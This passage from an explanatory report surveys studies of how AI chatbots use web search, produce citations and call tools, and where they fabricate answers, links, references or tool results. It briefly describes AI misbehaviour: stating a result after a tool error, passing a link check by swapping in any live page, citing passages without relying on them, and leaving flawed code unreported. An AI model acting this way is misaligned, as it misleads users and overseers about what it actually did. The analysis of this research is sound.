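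Search may also change a model's stated confidence. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of similarly confident answers, was 8 to 14 percentage points with search off and 17 to 27 points with search on. Kale concludes that the models became overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5-mini's gap of 27 points. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, a model that was only overconfident would have an average gap no larger than its share of wrong answers, which for GPT-5-mini was 15.4%. It must also have been underconfident about some right answers, or the figures contain an error.

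### Requests for search that return no citation

A reply sometimes shows no sign of a search even when the developer asked for one. For *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 2,400 requests to four models on 24 July 2026, asking them to recommend estate agents, car sales staff and insurance brokers in European cities. Every request asked for live web search, but 177 replies (7.4%) contained no citation.

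| Model | Replies without a citation (of 600) | Of these, clarifying questions | Other replies without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 (22.8%) | 136 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 31 (5.2%) | 0 | 31 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 7 (1.2%) | 0 | 7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2 (0.3%) | 0 | 2 |

OpenAI's model gave far more uncited replies than the others, but 136 of its 137 asked the user a clarifying question, such as which Dublin they meant, which needs no source. Without these clarifying questions, 41 uncited answers remain, or 1.7% of all requests, and 31 of them came from Gemini. Żatuchin counted a reply as a clarifying question if it had fewer than 700 characters and contained a question mark, so a few short answers may be among the 136.

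An uncited answer doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, because it may have searched without citing anything. A mistake earlier in the study gives a clearer case of answering from memory. Żatuchin, of the company Rankfor.AI, first sent the 600 OpenAI requests to an interface that doesn't support web search for this family of models. The interface accepted them anyway, and the model answered them all from memory. Żatuchin later found the problem and repeated the requests through the right interface. A company that made the same mistake in a product would give customers answers from memory while believing they came from the web, even if the model never falsely claimed to have searched.

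### Searching to confirm a guess

A model can also search many times while relying mostly on memory. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that describe a person, place or thing through obscure clues, so finding it should take persistent browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that, without tools, the models tested solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right.

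MiniMax M2.5, an open model, had the highest score from memory, more than twice that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the lowest. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bringing their scores close together, at 73.0% and 69.8%.

The researchers then used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and labels that show which documents support each answer. They deleted the supporting documents and let six open models search the rest. The table shows the share of questions solved in at least one of four attempts.

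| Model | From memory | Searching without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search than with none. The scores from memory contradict *DeepStress* (2026), another study of search agents, which says models can't answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents because the library is too recent.

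The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% could have several explanations. The library still contained misleading documents, which look relevant but don't support the answer, and these may have led the models to abandon answers they remembered correctly. The researchers think a good agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing. But the scores count only correct answers. A model that remembers a name, finds no support for it and reports that instead of answering would lose the point, though many users would prefer this to an unchecked guess. The experiment therefore shows that a failed search can make a model less accurate than memory alone, but not that it makes the model fabricate more.

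Records of the searches are better evidence that the models rely on their guesses. For every model, more than half of the queries depended on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. A model that suspects Edith Crane designed the Harrowmere clock tower might repeatedly search for "Edith Crane architect" and never find the page that names someone else.

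Guessing first is an efficient way to search when the guess is good, but it works badly for facts the model has never seen. The researchers therefore wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model solved fewer than 2% of them. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.1% on BrowseComp to 43.2% on the new set. People using web search solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% of a sample from the new set, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research.

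*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) found a similar pattern with 800 machine-written questions about recent facts. Leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. A high score on an older search benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can find things it doesn't already know.

### Same-day news in six languages

A model should have little choice but to search when asked about recent news, since the events happened after its training ended. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each question came from that day's BBC News reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Turkish, and had five possible answers.

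With search on, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. These scores overstate how accurate the chatbots are when they have to write their own answers, which lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 71% on one later day's questions. With search off, accuracy on the English questions dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models could still infer many answers from what they knew about the people and places in the news.

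The researchers also wrote English questions containing a false detail and gave 100 to each of four models. One was about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and one of its options was the BBC's description of the nine victims. The right choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". On ordinary English questions from the same days, these models got 88% to 96% right.

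| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5's 19% was little better than chance, which is about 17% with six options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified the false detail far more often than it declined to answer, so on at least 32 of the 100 questions it identified the detail and still picked a specific answer. This is close to what a trained inclination to guess would produce. But the wording of the option to decline may also have made models less likely to choose it, since a model that has read the real report has plenty of information, including evidence that the question is wrong. In an ordinary conversation it could correct the user, so the 19% is a poor estimate of how GPT-5 handles users' own mistakes.

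Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors from the main test. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot hadn't found any sufficiently relevant page. None of the five answer options let the chatbots abstain, so they had to guess, and these errors don't show whether they would have declined if allowed. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had found a related source with different details and reported it faithfully. In 8.2%, it had overridden the evidence with its own beliefs, and in 3.3% it had misread the right source. All three classifying models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so small differences between these shares mean little.

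Suzgun and colleagues conclude that chatbots almost always give the right answer once they find the right source. Kale's annotators also found few reading errors. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp*, by contrast, ignored most of the supporting documents they retrieved. This is probably because the tasks differ. The answer to a news question is one detail that a single page states directly. A document in BrowseComp-Plus may support only one clue among several, and an agent has to recognise that the document is useful before it knows the answer.

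Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered from English maritime pages that put the share at 10% to 12%. A reader who followed the citation would find the chatbot's figure on the cited page.

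### When the source itself is weak

Even when search works as intended, a poor page can lead to a false or doubtful answer. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the pages that AI systems cite, rather than their answers. They put 100 questions about shopping, facts, debates and other subjects to eight language models, three AI search tools and Google, and collected 3,996 sources. A language model then rated each page from one to five on eight criteria, including relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and the website's standing.

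GPT-5's sources scored highest overall, with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok-4.1-Fast's with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, with Google's top five results in the middle of that group. GPT-5 led on factual accuracy and website authority, but its pages were slightly less relevant to the question than Google's. It seems to select trustworthy pages over more directly relevant ones. On the 45 pages that people also graded, the automatic scores differed from the human ones by 0.4 to 0.9 points per criterion. Many of the gaps between systems are smaller than that, so only GPT-5's lead looks fairly secure.

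Yet GPT-5 came fifth of six in the news test. A reputable page doesn't help if it covers a different event or gives a different figure. GPT-5 also cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers there, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. The BBC restricts AI companies' web crawlers, so a company that respects those restrictions may have to rely on other outlets' versions of a story.

Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality, but their evidence is thin. It includes a comparison of nine systems on only 20 questions from HotpotQA. GPT-5 had the best sources and the most correct answers. GPT-4o had the fewest correct answers, though its sources ranked fourth. The source scores are also averages over all 100 questions, so they don't describe the pages behind those 20 answers.

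A second experiment paired two DeepSeek models, one that reasons step by step and one that doesn't, with the search tools Gensee and Tavily. With Gensee, the model without reasoning scored 76.0 for its sources and the reasoning model scored 74.1. With Tavily, they scored 70.1 and 75.8. Jin and colleagues argue that good search can replace reasoning, but one of them works for Gensee, and the scores again measure the sources rather than the answers.

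A search for a laptop that had to meet several requirements suggests how reasoning made up for the weaker tool. Tavily returned pages that each covered only one requirement. The model without reasoning used those pages as they were, while the reasoning model identified what was missing and searched for it with Tavily.

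## What citations fix and what they leave wrong

After a search, a chatbot usually puts links or numbered sources next to its claims. A citation gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim or even that the page exists. The errors that can occur depend on how the system produces its citations.

### Where a citation comes from

Suppose a chatbot with no search tool names Edith Crane as the architect of Harrowmere's clock tower and cites a booklet. It has to produce the citation from memory, as it did the name. It generates the booklet's title and author piece by piece, like the rest of its text, so the booklet may not exist, or a real title may appear with the wrong author. The claim can also be wrong when the reference is accurate, because a model may have learned a title from the many web pages that repeat it without being trained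 on the text itself.

A system with search can number the passages in the model's input, and the model can write "[2]" after a sentence based on passage 2. If ordinary code turns that number into a link, the model can't invent an address, but it can still write the wrong number or cite passage 2 for a claim that isn't in it. Some systems have the model write the web address itself, and it can then garble or invent one even after a successful search.

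Other systems write the answer first and then look for sources. For the sentence about Edith Crane, a program might attach the page with the most similar wording, which could be the council page that doesn't mention an architect. It might also find a page that does name her, and the citation would then be correct even though the model never used the page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model relied on that source. Readers who open the page can check the claim without knowing whether the citation is faithful, but those who take the link as a sign of research can be misled, because these systems also add links to answers written from memory.

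A stricter method is to have the model copy a quotation from a page and a program check that the same words appear there. A quotation that passes may still not support the claim. A model could accurately quote "The mayor laid the foundation stone in 1887" from a council page and cite it as evidence that builders finished the tower that year.

| How the system produces a citation | Invented source | Source that doesn't support the claim | Claim that comes from memory |
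|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls it | Possible | Possible | Always |
| Cites a numbered passage while writing | Possible only if the model writes the address | Possible | Possible |
| Matches a source to the finished answer | Ruled out if the source is a search result | Possible | Usual |
| Copies a quotation that a program checks | Ruled out | Possible | Possible in the words around the quotation |

Outsiders usually can't see which method a commercial chatbot uses, so researchers test the citations themselves.

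### A test that reads the sources

Fan and colleagues designed the main part of their HalluHard benchmark to test whether sources contain what models attribute to them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford test of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, so the tested models had probably seen the papers in training. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had between 5 and 30.

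Each question opens a three-turn conversation. After the model's first and second answers, another language model, playing the user, reads the exchange and asks a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three subjects with citations and judged up to five claims per answer, which makes at most 1,500 claims per subject. For each claim, an automatic judge searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then makes two decisions:

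- The reference passes only if the source exists and every detail that the model gave is right. A real court case with the wrong year fails.
- The content passes only if the source fully supports the claim. A mostly accurate claim with one unsupported detail fails.

A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. One such claim, that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, cites the paper that introduced the benchmark, with the correct authors and year. The paper exists, but it describes questions chosen so that their answers should not change over time. A reader who looked up only the reference would have missed the error.

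The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references, but less often on content. Fan and colleagues ran 15 model configurations without search and only two with it, partly because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini returned. The table shows the two models they tested both ways.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
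| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest average error rate of all 15 configurations, and the small GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1%. With search, Opus 4.5 had a lower average than GPT-5.2-thinking. These averages combine the share of programming responses with at least one error and the share of claims with errors in the other subjects. Across only the three subjects with citations, search cut the average from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

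Search didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal questions. Its rate rose by about two points, which probably isn't meaningful, because the rate without search also varied by several points with reasoning effort and showed no clear pattern. It was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

These percentages are far higher than the 4.5% of wrong claims that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in ordinary conversations. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, required a citation for every factual claim and gave no credit for partial support. The judge also checks only claims that come with a citation, so the rate leaves out anything a model invents without citing a source. All the models date from 2025, and their makers have since released better ones.

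### Real papers, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues published reference failures and content-grounding failures separately. The last column of the table is all failures minus reference failures, which gives the share of claims that cite a real source with correct details but aren't fully supported by it.

| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Either | Sound reference, unsupported claim |
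|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the false references for both models. But GPT-5.2-thinking cited a sound reference for an unsupported claim almost as often with search (46.2%) as without it (47.2%).

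Search did improve how GPT-5.2-thinking handled real sources, though. With search, 93.6% of its claims had a sound reference, compared with 71.9% without. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that the cited source did not fully support fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. Paper titles appear often on the web, but details of the methods and results usually appear only in the full text, so a model without search may reproduce the title but guess the contents. A model with search finds the paper, but many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. If a model retrieves only an abstract or search snippet, it can cite the right paper and still have to guess the details.

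The PDF problem may also explain the gap between the two models. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT cited more research papers, so Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because its sources were easier to read. A specialist might still prefer a link to the original paper.

The judge's limits could widen this gap. If it selects 1,500 words from a long PDF and misses the relevant paragraph, it marks a true claim as unsupported. This is less likely with a short encyclopedia article. The judge disagreed with the human annotators on about 12% of content decisions. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, nearly 40% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims would remain unsupported.

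### Invented functions and repeated mistakes

In programming, the equivalent of a false reference is a package or function that doesn't exist, and Fan and colleagues adapted their test to look for these. GPT-5-mini, with web search, checks each response for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to something invented. One such call fails the whole response. Some of the questions encourage these errors. One asks for five Scala libraries that do a specialised job, and if fewer than five exist, a model can follow the instruction only by making some up.

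Search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate, from 32.2% to 15.8%. The rate fell in all four programming languages, including from 30.0% to 11.3% in Python. Opus 4.5's rate rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%, mostly because of Elixir, a less common language, where it went from 23.3% to 32.0%. With 150 responses per language and 600 in all, the overall rise for Opus could be chance, but the improvement for GPT is too large for that. Perhaps GPT-5.2-thinking looked up the documentation of the functions it used and Opus 4.5 answered mostly from memory, but we can't confirm this from the failure rates alone.

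In law, research and medicine, the failure rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes because they take the whole conversation as input for each new answer. They counted how many of the incorrect references in the first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20.5%), GPT-5.2-thinking 19 of 152 (12.5%) and Opus 4.5 10 of 256 (3.9%).

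A user who doesn't correct a false reference may therefore see it again and could take the repetition as confirmation. But ten repeated references can't explain much of a rise over hundreds of claims. The follow-up questions may also contribute. The prompt for the legal conversations requires the model playing the user to ask specific questions that build on the discussion, and more specific questions require details that are harder to recall. In programming, where follow-ups also became narrower, the failure rate fell with each turn. A request to fix one function gives a model fewer chances to invent a library than a request to build a whole program. So the kind of follow-up may matter as much as the earlier mistakes.

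### Links that lead nowhere

Reading a source takes time, but a program can check whether a web address works in a second or so. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses cited by ten systems that had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two are research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and the other eight search once and answer.

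Rao and colleagues counted a link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. They made an exception for errors that refuse access to the page, because websites often refuse automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

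| System | Links | Dead | Never archived, so probably invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
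| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links conservative, but the figures could be too high or too low. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as invented. Some invented links may also go uncounted because they lead to a working page by accident, for instance if a website redirects every unknown address to its home page.

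The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The higher rate is due entirely to Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, below the average of the simpler systems, so writing long reports doesn't have to produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suspect that Google's agent blended the addresses of pages it had retrieved, while OpenAI's may have linked only to pages it had visited, but they couldn't inspect how either agent works.

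For a reader, the number of links matters as well as the rate. Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, or about 15 invented links and 6 stale ones at these rates. OpenAI's gave 41, of which one or two were invented.

The four OpenAI models without an agent produced about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them (the zeros in the last column). More than half of the dead links from the two Claude models had once worked. A slightly outdated search index will return some pages that have since disappeared, so links that once worked are a sign that a model copied its addresses from search results. The OpenAI models had no such dead links, which suggests that they wrote at least some addresses from memory, even though they had search.

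Rao and colleagues also gave 2,177 questions, written by experts in 32 fields, to three newer models and collected 168,021 links. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest dead links, at 4.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 8.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in medicine and healthcare. These percentages include stale links, so the medical figure may partly reflect health websites that reorganise their pages. GPT-5.1 gave more than four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with twice the rate of dead links, so a long list of sources doesn't show that a model chose them carefully.

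### Letting the model check its own links

A program can find dead links before publication as well as after. Rao and colleagues gave the three newer models a tool that reports whether an address works and whether the archive has a record of it. The models could use the tool repeatedly while answering 435 of the experts' questions, and could replace or drop the links that failed.

The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another table, the paper classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 0.6% confirmed dead. That table covers all the links a model proposed, so it may include some that the model later removed.

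The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, because of paywalls, blocked visitors and other unclear responses. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for all three models, the true rates after checking with the 83-line tool are roughly 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3% for the other two, which is still a large improvement.

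The improvement depends on the model. GPT-5-nano used the tool but often proposed rejected addresses again, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still bad.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and Rao and colleagues tested only whether pages exist. When the tool flags a dead link, a model can pass the check by substituting any live page on a similar subject. This replaces a reference failure, which a reader notices with one click, with a content-grounding failure, which a reader discovers only by reading the page. Support was already the weaker point of early search chatbots. Rao and colleagues report that *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the chatbots' sentences. To repair citations properly, a tool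 would have to compare each claim with its page, as HalluHard's judge does, which takes far more work than testing a link.

### False references to real works

Many scholarly references contain no web address, so a program has to check titles, authors and other details. A mistake in these details doesn't necessarily mean the whole reference was invented. In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) examined whether each of 423 false references from a public collection of real-world citations could still lead a reader to one particular work.

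Of the 423 references, 252 (60%) pointed to a single identifiable work. In 185 of these, only the authors were wrong. Another 33 had errors in both the title and the authors, and 8 in the title alone. The remaining 26 had the wrong year, venue, link or similar details. The other 171 references pointed to no identifiable work, or to several equally plausible ones. Some of the wrong author lists may be human errors, since people miscopied references long before chatbots existed.

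HalluHard's judge would fail all 423, but the two groups affect a reader differently. A reader with the correct title and the wrong authors will probably find the paper in a minute, while one with an invented title may search for an hour and still not know whether the paper exists.

CiteAnchor, the checking system that Tong and colleagues built, treats the two questions separately. It works in these steps:

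1. It decides whether the reference is to a paper, a book or a web page, and looks it up in suitable databases. It turns to a general web search only if they have no plausible match.
2. It compares each detail with the records it finds and notes whether they agree, contradict each other or leave the detail out. A missing detail proves nothing either way.
3. It judges whether the reference is valid, allowing for harmless differences such as a preprint and its published version having different years.
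4. If the reference is false, it looks for the real work behind it. It proposes a correction only if the evidence supports exactly one candidate, and otherwise offers none.

The last step lets the system abstain, which matters because a system that always proposes a correction would itself cite works that nobody meant.

Tong and colleagues tested detection on the full collection, which has 467 false references and 2,889 valid ones. When GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged the references from memory, it caught 120 of the false ones and wrongly flagged 54 valid ones. As part of CiteAnchor, the same model caught 378, again with 54 false alarms. The databases alone don't explain this gain, because when the model had to reach a verdict in a single step from the same records, its score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, fell from 84 to 64 out of 100.

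To succeed on each of the 423 references, a system had to recognise that the reference was false and then either name the right work or correctly offer none. CiteAnchor succeeded on 74.7%, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna with ordinary web search. With a smaller open model, CiteAnchor reached 70.7%, while the same model with its own browsing tools reached about 5%.

False alarms look few because about one in seven references in the collection is false. Suppose only 1 in 100 references submitted to a conference is false. Among 10,000 references, CiteAnchor would catch about 81 of the 100 false ones but also flag about 185 of the 9,900 valid ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automatic reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers, which seems the right way to use such a tool. The reviewers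 would still have to read the cited works to learn whether they support the text, because CiteAnchor checks only the reference, not the sentence that cites it.

### Does citing prevent fabrication?

Search and checking tools work on citations from outside the model. A developer can also train a model to cite, hoping it will stay closer to its documents. Pandya (2026) tried this in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* on six small open models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model received a user's question with numbered passages and had to reply with citations such as "[1]".

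The models trained first on translation between English and Hindi, then on English dialogues with citations, and then on dialogues in both languages. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct citations but changed almost nothing. An automatic judge measured the share of replies with unsupported claims.

After the dialogue training, that share was 0.0% for four of the six models and between 1% and 2% for the other two. These results are weaker evidence for teaching models to cite than they seem, because several of the models had little room to improve. Flan-T5-Base started at 0.5%, Flan-T5-XL at 1.1% and Gemma 2 2B at 1.4%.

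The English results for individual models raise a bigger doubt. The citation score in the table compares a model's citations with the expected ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Stage | Replies with unsupported claims | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | Before training | 16.0% | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | After translation | 81.0% | 0.29 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | After English dialogues with citations | 0.0% | 0.00 |
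| Gemma 2 2B | Before training | 2.3% | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | After translation | 0.1% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | After English dialogues with citations | 0.0% | 0.98 |

According to the judge, LLaMA 3.2 1B stopped making unsupported claims at the same stage that it stopped citing in English. Gemma 2 2B's rate of unsupported claims fell almost to zero before it was trained on any examples with citations, while its citations got much worse. Citing therefore can't be the only cause of the improvement, and it doesn't seem to have been necessary in these two cases.

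Pandya thinks LLaMA 3.2 1B learned to avoid specific claims and wrote only vague text that the judge had no reason to mark down. Such text would score well on this measure, but the English reply that Pandya quotes isn't vague. Asked whether customers may bring their own alcohol to a particular Pizza Hut, the model correctly answers that they may not, then adds a string of pointless questions about reservations. One reply can't show what the model did in thousands of others, but this one fits just as well with the explanation that the model learned to take answers from the passages without learning to cite them.

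The zeros are open to question because no person checked the replies. When Flan-T5-Base's rate of unsupported claims reached zero in English, it scored only 0.12 on a second automatic measure, meant to measure whether replies are consistent with the passages. If both measures worked well, a model without unsupported claims should have scored much higher. To isolate the effect of citing, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same dialogues, removing the citation markers for one, and have people compare the results.

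Pandya also tested whether the models' citations depended on their sources by removing the cited passage and asking the question again. If the model took its answer from that passage, the citation should disappear. For Flan-T5-Base, 65% of citations disappeared before training and 89% after training on the bilingual dialogues, so its citations depended more on the passages after training. For Mistral 7B, the share fell from 77% to zero. The trained model kept citing passages that were no longer there, although its overall citation score was 0.77. Gemma 2 2B also fell to zero, but it gave almost no citations on the 100 examples in this test, so its result means little.

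Mistral 7B wrote a marker such as "[1]" whatever the passages contained, apparently because it had learned that a reply should include one. If the right answer is usually in passage 1, these citations score highly and are often correct in Wallat and colleagues' sense without being faithful. A developer can detect this by deleting a passage and repeating the question, but a user of a finished chatbot can't do that and has to open the source and read it.

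## Tools that compute or act, and false reports of using them

A search gives a model text that it still has to interpret, while a calculator or a database gives it a finished value to copy. When a model without tools is asked to multiply two six-digit numbers, it predicts the digits of the answer the same way it predicts a name or a date. With a calculator, the model writes only the two numbers and the operation, and an ordinary program works out the product.

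A database query can show whether a record exists, and a package lookup can do the same for software. For example, an assistant can check whether a package is in Python's public package index before recommending it. A lookup would catch the invented packages that HalluHard counts, but not the invented functions. Even a real package may not do what the model claims, just as a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the model's claim.

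### Where invention can enter a calculation

Using a tool takes four steps:

1. The developer puts a description of the tool in the model's input, with its name and the parameters it accepts.
2. The model writes a call, which is text in a fixed format, such as average(column = "visitors").
3. The developer's software detects the call, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.
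4. The model continues its answer, using the result.

A tool's result reaches the model only through step 3. If no tool is connected, nothing pauses the model after the call, so it can write an invented result in the same format as a real one.

Suppose a user uploads a table of visitors to the Harrowmere clock tower from January to June. The figures are 120, 135, a blank for March, when the counter was broken, then 210, 265 and 290. The average of the five recorded months is 1,020 ÷ 5, or 204. The model can still make a mistake at several steps.

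| Where the error enters | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Retypes the table into its code and fills in 180 for March | 200 |
| Choice of call | Uses a function that counts the blank as zero | 170 |
| Reading of the result | Gets back the average and the median, and reports the median | 210 |
| Final report | Gets an error message and states an average anyway | Any number |

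The program's arithmetic is correct in the first three rows. The 180 for March and the average stated after an error message are fabrications. The other two answers are mistakes, unless the model adds a false claim, such as that it had checked how the program handled the blank.

Anthropic included the zero problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. The test gives Claude a small data set with a few broken measurements, sometimes with code that turns them into zeros. Claude has to notice and fix the problem before reporting the number the user asked for. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. It also calls these "toy" evaluations and expects them to predict less about long tasks, where such failures are most likely.

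Software can reject some invalid tool calls before running them, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or one that includes an invented parameter. Invented values for valid parameters are harder to catch. A model that doesn't know a customer's account number may make one up, and if the number belongs to someone else, the database will return real records about the wrong person.

### Invented tools and reasoning training

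Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested what models do when the tool they need is missing. They chose 296 tools and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory. In the no-tool test, the user names a tool, such as one that finds a restaurant's address, but the model has no tools. In the wrong-tool test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model can't complete any of these requests, so it should say that it lacks the tool. Another language model judged whether each response made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

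| Model | Version | Failed, no tool | Failed, wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 100% |
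| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

(A distilled model has learned to imitate another model's answers, in this case those of a model known for its reasoning.)

The most informative comparison is between the two copies of Qwen2.5 7B trained with reinforcement learning on the same tool-use tasks with the same rewards. Only one had to reason before each call, and it invented far more tools. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely linked to the reasoning step, rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

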